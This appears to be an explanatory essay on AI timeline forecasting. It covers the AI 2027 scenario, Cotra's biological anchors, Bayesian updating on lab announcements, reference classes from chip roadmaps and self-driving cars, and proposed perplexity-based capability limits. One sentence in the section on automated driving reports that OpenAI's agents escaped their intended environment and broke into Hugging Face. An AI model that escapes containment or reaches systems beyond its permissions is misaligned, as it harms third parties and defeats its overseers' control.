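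The panel's forecasts have shifted in the same direction as events. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, as important as electricity was, rose from 38 to 53 percent.

### AI 2027, a forecast that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite error in its first year. It describes AI taking over its own development and surpassing human ability during 2027, and gives figures along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, compares those figures with what happened.

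| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising through 2025 | Near the level assumed for the start of 2025 |

Overall, they estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which gives a waiting-time ratio of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The estimate depends on how the predictions are weighted. Equal weighting gives a median of 84 percent, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the authors thought deserved less weight.

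The grade for research speed-up may be too harsh. In a comment on its blog, the AI Futures Project (2026) explained that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 because of a METR study published after the scenario. The scenario started from too high a level, so actual progress looked behind even though the speed-up grew during the year. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate of about 2 times for Anthropic includes causes other than AI, but it suggests that the gap found in February had narrowed.

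At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI's takeover of AI research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which shifted the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Unlike most roadmap writers, they had published enough numbers in advance for anyone to adjust the dates.

### Biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s came from a model rather than a poll. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who also made the estimate of AI research speed described earlier, tried to work out how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra used several "biological anchors", including the computation done by a human brain and by all animal brains over evolution, and then estimated when developers would be able to afford that much. The model's central estimate was in the 2050s.

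The quantity that matters is effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training methods use it. If it grows by a factor g each year, covering a distance of 12 orders of magnitude takes

12 / log₁₀ g years

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and a later version of the model assumed growth of about 3.6 times a year, while later data showed 10.7 times. The formula gives 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. The full model's dates differ because it averages over several distances, but the effect is similar. When an analyst put the newer figures into the later version, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

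Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the measured gain was about 200 percent. The assumption came mainly from a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had the least research behind it. Correcting this assumption alone would raise annual growth from 3.6 times to about 8.3 times and shorten the 22 years to 13.

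Cotra was much closer on spending and on the price of computation. Those had longer records, and the trends in them held.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". This is also a forecast, because no system has met the definition yet and the model's timing error is unresolved. In 2026, the institute's expert panel still gave a median of 2050. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, even allowing for different definitions, and the panel's recent record on mathematics and time horizons is a reason to doubt that its date is the more reliable one.

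### Benchmarks and practical effects

A common summary of this record is that forecasters underestimate AI's test performance and overestimate its practical effects. The 2022 tournament and the survey dates for mathematics support the first half, but forecasts for 2025 fit much less well. These include a public survey by the website AI Digest, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises.

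| Forecast | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: four AI milestones | Test | Too cautious |
| 2026 panel: time horizon at the end of 2026 | Test | Probably too cautious; nearly reached by May |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench in mid-2025 | Test | Too bold, 85% against 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench at the end of 2025 | Test | Too bold, 88% against 81% |
| AI Digest survey: revenue of AI companies | Practical | Too cautious by a factor of about 2 |
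| *AI 2027*: speed-up of AI research in 2025 | Practical | Too bold |
| AI Digest survey: AI as a public concern | Practical | Too bold |

The AI Digest forecasters overestimated progress on two of the four tests but were about right on benchmarks as a whole. Their largest practical error was an underestimate. They were probably more interested in rapid AI progress than the 2022 participants, and they had three more years of surprises to learn from.

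The way test scores rise over time may explain part of the pattern. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a correct answer grow eightfold every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7% | 5% | 30% | 77% | 96% |

After year 1, someone who extends the recent gain of about 4 points a year expects 9 percent in year 2, but the score is 30. After year 3, the same method predicts more than 100 percent for year 4, but the score is 96. Steady progress therefore exceeds such forecasts at the bottom of the scale and falls short of them near the top. SWE-bench scores had reached 72 percent when *AI 2027* appeared, which may be why its forecast was too high, unlike most. Laboratories also put effort into tests because they can check the answers automatically and train directly on similar problems, as they can in mathematics with computer-checked proofs.

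Practical work usually requires many steps to go right. An agent that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), unless it or a person catches the mistakes. People also have to answer its messages, accept its work and change their habits. Revenue depends less on all this, because customers will pay for a tool that helps with some of the steps. That could be why revenue grew faster than forecast while research sped up less.

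In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of doing each of five others. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, scores these forecasts as of 13 August. AI had progressed much further in mathematics than in organising events. Several systems had earned full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, one of the likely tasks. AI had also arguably done one of the unlikely tasks, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, although people doubted that it could write up the paper well. Cotra could not find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party, another likely task, and AI was still far from organising a wedding with 100 guests, an unlikely one.

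Cotra judged that milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast tend to be easier for AI. For example, a forecaster can state the Riemann hypothesis in one line and a computer can check a proof of it, but much of the work in planning a wedding is finding out what the couple want.

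## How much a published date should change an estimate

OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, while the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel for a broader kind of AI is 2050. A reader who wants a single estimate has to decide how much a published date should change it. The calculations below illustrate the steps with invented probabilities.

### What one announcement is worth

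Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some capability is no more than three years away. A laboratory then publishes a date three years ahead. The reader judges that the laboratory would publish such a date with probability 0.8 if the capability were that close, and with probability 0.5 if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

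(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 = 0.29

so the estimate rises from 20 to 29 percent. The calculation is quicker in odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). Multiplying by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, gives odds of 0.4, which is again 29 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often the laboratory would announce a date for something that is not close.

| Chance of announcement if close | Chance of announcement if not close | Likelihood ratio | 20 percent becomes |
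|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 80% |

The lack of a published date is also evidence. If the laboratory in the first calculation publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate should fall from 20 to 9 percent. Readers are likely to miss this adjustment because people rarely report that a company has not announced something.

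Self-driving car companies would have scored badly on this test, since they published many dates and met hardly any of them. AI laboratories have too short a record to estimate their ratio well, but it should be higher for statements that put the laboratory at a disadvantage. Pachocki (2026) explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that when OpenAI's chief scientist published internal measurements of the company's models, he accepted that competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. A company with little progress to report would have had less reason to do that.

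The probabilities should also be based on the exact words of the announcement. OpenAI's goal in October 2025 was a "true automated AI researcher". According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki later wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its own researchers. A laboratory could write that in almost any circumstances, so the later statement's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

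### Ten announcements

If ten laboratories each published such a date and their statements were independent, the reader could multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times. That is a factor of about 110, which would take the estimate from 20 to 96 percent. But laboratories watch the same benchmarks, hire each other's staff and read each other's forecasts, so they tend to be wrong together. For n statements whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the equivalent number of independent statements is

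n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten statements with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. They multiply the odds by 1.6^1.22, or about 1.8, which raises the estimate to 31 percent, barely more than after one announcement. Even a thousand such statements would count as no more than 1.25 independent ones.

The formula is a rough guide for statements of this kind, and nobody has measured the correlation among AI laboratories' errors. If it were 0.3, ten statements would be worth 2.7 independent ones, and the estimate would reach 47 percent. Agreement alone doesn't establish that the correlation is high, because accurate forecasts also agree. Checking where each date came from is more useful. For automated driving, Agrawal and colleagues found that most articles with a timeline had taken it from somewhere else.

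### Stretching the stated wait

A reader can also ignore the laboratory's motives and multiply the stated wait by the ratios from past cases. This gives a separate estimate to compare with the one from Bayes' rule. Applying both corrections in turn would count the same announcement twice.

OpenAI announced its March 2028 target for an automated researcher 29 months ahead. Building one requires methods that nobody has yet made to work, so one possible comparison is with the seven milestones in the 2001 chip roadmap that needed solutions manufacturers did not yet have in production.

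| Milestone | Stated wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm half-pitch in memory | 6 years | 6 years | 1.0 |
| Metal gates | 6 years | 6 years | 1.0 |
| High-k insulator | 4 years | 6 years | 1.5 |
| Transistors with several gates | 6 years | 10 years | 1.7 |
| Successor to optical lithography | 9 years | 17 years | 1.9 |
| 450 mm wafers | 12 years | At least 25 years | At least 2.1 |
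| 11.5 GHz clock | 9 years | At least 25 years | At least 2.8 |

The median ratio is 1.7, however late the two unresolved cases are. Multiplying OpenAI's stated wait of 29 months by that ratio gives about 48 months, which moves the date to late 2029. Two of the seven milestones arrived on time, which suggests a roughly 29 percent chance that OpenAI will meet its date. Another two took more than twice the stated wait, so there is a similar chance that the researcher will not exist by August 2030.

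Leaving out the unresolved cases would lower the median ratio only to 1.5. But the longest wait among the remaining cases would be 1.9 times the stated one, so the researcher would seem certain to arrive by the middle of 2030.

The estimate also changes if March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, because the two cases with a ratio of 1.0 no longer apply. The median ratio of the other five is 1.9, which moves the estimate to May 2030, about half a year later than before.

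Seven cases are too few for percentages this exact, and they are not a fair sample. The larger problem is that chip manufacturing methods may be the wrong comparison for AI.

### Chips, clocks or cars

Other past cases give very different dates for the same target.

| Past case | Ratio | March 2028 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10-micrometre features, 1992 roadmap | 0.73 to 0.80 | August to October 2027 |
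| 11.5 GHz clock, 2001 roadmap | At least 2.8 | July 2032 or later |
| Level 3 driving in traffic jams, 2015 roadmap | 2.3 to 3.5 | June 2031 to April 2034 |

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one. People who expect AI soon tend to compare it with chip density, which also improved steadily and then sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. AI laboratories also have several ways to make progress, as chip makers did. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models still became much more capable, because OpenAI improved the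 later stages of training and taught them to reason before answering.

The comparison is weaker for thresholds such as an automated researcher. The roadmap forecast a half-pitch of 90 nanometres directly, but nobody knows which index score corresponds to a system that can run a research project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, responded to OpenAI's figures by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

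Sceptics compare AI to processor clock speed, which stalled after about thirty years of growth. The growth in spending, chips and electricity behind AI can't continue at its present rate forever either. OpenAI's text-prediction measure was flat for a long stretch, which looked like a stall, but it began to improve quickly again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. Nobody has identified a limit that would block every route to automated research, as heat blocked every route to an 11.5 GHz processor. Such a limit could still exist, so a reader should keep some probability for dates much later than any laboratory has published.

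Automated driving resembles AI research in other ways. In both fields, companies competing for capital set dates for the first working example of something new. A self-driving car also has to handle an endless variety of unusual situations, as does an AI that runs a long project alone. But a laboratory can use an automated researcher in its own offices without vehicle approval or private buyers, and a failed experiment usually does less harm than a crash. Safety failures can still interrupt the work, as they did for Cruise's taxis. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

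The best comparison probably depends on what the date refers to. If it refers to a benchmark score, which improves in small steps and by many routes, chip density is a reasonable guide. Automated driving seems a closer comparison for AI doing research without help. Encouragingly, driverless taxis reached chosen districts years before private cars could drive themselves across a continent. The abilities of OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven, so AI may automate some kinds of research close to the published date and others many years later.

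### The argument over outside views

An outside view estimates an outcome from what happened in a reference class of similar cases, whereas an inside view works through the details of the case itself. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how far each can be trusted for advanced AI in a long online debate in 2008 and afterwards. *Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) sets out their positions and proposes a compromise.

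Hanson recommends outside views even for difficult cases. He thinks it is far too easy to invent a new mechanism or theory, and that people should test new ones on familiar matters, where they know enough to notice mistakes. For the distant future, he thinks they should rely on ideas that have already worked elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, for familiar problems such as predicting when a student will finish a thesis. He thinks the method fails when the underlying causes have changed, because people just end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For those problems he prefers a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster thinks through the causes but draws only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side. Such a view might support the claim that AI will at some point greatly speed up its own development,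 but it could hardly support a particular month in 2028. Anyone who needs a date therefore has to rely at least partly on past cases or trends.

Muehlhauser thinks outside views work best when the past cases have similar causes, and inside views work best when people understand the causes well but have few similar cases. One example of an inside view in his essay is a physics-based prediction that processor speeds would stop rising around 2005. The prediction was right, and anyone extrapolating from decades of success would have missed the change. But he chose the example in hindsight, and similar predictions about the end of optical lithography had been wrong.

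The essay's remedy is to use several outside views, weight them by relevance, and then adjust the result for anything special about the present case. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own general liking for Asian food, but should adjust the answer if they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet.

With invented numbers for OpenAI's March 2028 target, two readers could agree on what each comparison implies and differ only in the weights:

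| Comparison | Chance of arrival by March 2028 | Weight, first reader | Weight, second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Clock speed | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Automated driving | 15% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Combined estimate | | 53% | 27% |

The calculation narrows their disagreement to a factor of two, though it doesn't settle who is right. It also shows that they should argue about driving and chip density rather than clock speed. They should average probabilities instead of dates, because a milestone that may never arrive has no average date.

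Adding more comparisons doesn't always help. In the discussion of *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post on the same problem, the writer complains that people use poor reference classes because they can't find better ones. A poor comparison should get a weight near zero even if it is the only one available.

### Whether AI dates can fulfil themselves

The chip makers' record also depended on how far they could make their own forecasts come true. If publishing a date for an AI capability makes it arrive sooner, the estimate should reflect that effect as well as the evidence the date provides. For example, if the evidence from an announcement raises an estimate from 20 to 29 percent, and the money the announcement attracts then raises the odds by a tenth, the estimate becomes 31 percent.

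AI meets some of the conditions for this better than others. The planned investments are very large and depend on one another, since a data centre needs chips, electricity and customers at about the same time. An early date for powerful AI encourages everyone in that chain to invest. But the companies mostly coordinate through private contracts, as the leading chip makers did by 2015, so they have less need for a public schedule. And although their contracts secure computing power, they can't guarantee what a model trained with it will be able to do.

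Demand is strong too. Customers already pay for AI that helps with part of their work, and a laboratory that builds an automated researcher will be the first to use it. Buyers' indifference ended the level 3 car, but it is unlikely to be a problem here.

A shared measure of progress is harder to find for AI than for chips because benchmarks, unlike half-pitch, have a maximum score and stop being useful once models get close to it. Understanding AI follows scores on one benchmark, the MMLU exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting it. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating.

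Pachocki's proposed measure, perplexity, lasts longer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, which makes it as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower values are better. Researchers usually quote the loss, also called log-perplexity, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures:

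| Model or expectation | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 |

Each laboratory can measure this, but the results are hard to compare because laboratories divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI also concedes that its test set is small.

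Researchers only partly know how to reach the goal. They have well-tested scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it. Dennard's rules played a similar role for transistors, but they gave designers the properties they wanted to know rather than a loss. OpenAI expects "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 without specifying what they are. A published date could therefore help bring about more data centres, and perhaps a lower loss, more reliably than it could bring about an automated researcher.

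### AI that speeds up its own research

Chip makers used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the thinking. AI agents already do a growing share of AI research, which could change how the errors in past roadmaps apply to AI forecasts.

Suppose a laboratory thinks a capability needs six years of work at the old pace, but it needs ten. The table compares the forecast wait with the actual wait under three assumptions about the pace.

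| Pace of research | Wait if six years of work | Wait if ten years of work | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 6 years | 10 years | 1.67 |
| Doubles at once and stays there | 3 years | 5 years | 1.67 |
| Doubles smoothly every year | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 1.26 |

The last row assumes that the pace of research doubles each year, so the laboratory completes (2^T − 1)/ln 2 years of work, measured at the starting pace, in T years. It therefore gets through the overlooked work much faster, and the same misjudgement delays it by about seven months instead of four years. If AI research speeds up like this, stretching AI dates by ratios from chips or cars would make them too late.

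But assuming acceleration can also make an estimate wrong. A laboratory that expects the pace to double every year will plan to wait 2.4 years for work that would take six years at today's pace. If the pace doesn't rise, the wait will be 2.5 times as long as planned, even if the laboratory judged the amount of work correctly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits either of the last two rows, because one doubling doesn't show whether another will follow.

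Regular measurements would help distinguish them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. If the share of research done by AI rises while the overall pace stays flat, the lab has probably hit another limit, such as computing power for experiments.

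### Agreed limits

Until recently, AI companies seemed to share an interest in going faster. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If laboratories act on such calls, they could miss a published date because they chose to wait.

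On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they favour perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ", and would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

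This proposal is closer to a consensus roadmap than anything the AI industry has had, but it ties capabilities to safeguards instead of years. It also needs companies to trust one another, as the chip suppliers did. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories will fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking it. The next day, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounted to having no limits.

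Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but objects to a limit based on loss alone. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on loss would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, and they could also game the measure.

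Figures from Kaplan's post illustrate the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the scores for GPT-4o and o3. A Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), adds the other two models and the losses.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
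| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model may have a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives an extreme example of how such a rule could be gamed. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable.

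Ivanov also estimated how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). At that slower pace, a capability two years away would take about 3.8 years to arrive (2.7 to 5.7 years across the interval). Ivanov doubts how well the result applies to the leading laboratories. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because laboratories would move staff and computing power into whatever the limit did not cover.

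Amodei has proposed a different kind of limit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in US legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would directly limit the feedback that makes the earliest dates plausible, and a company could not opt out when a rival pulled ahead.

Readers can include these proposals in an estimate without deciding which one is best. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a capability has a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody limits development, and 10 percent if laboratories keep to a strict limit. With a 20 percent chance of a strict limit, the combined estimate is

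0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The proposals lower the estimate by only six percentage points, because a strict limit is still unlikely in this example. If governments or laboratories agreed on one and began to enforce it, the estimate would fall to 10 percent.

A laboratory that misses March 2028 because it kept to such a limit will have a positive timing error, as Audi did when no approval rule existed for its level 3 car. That error would be poor evidence that the laboratory's engineers had been too optimistic. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by stating in advance both the probability that laboratories could build the system by that date if they tried and the probability that they will.
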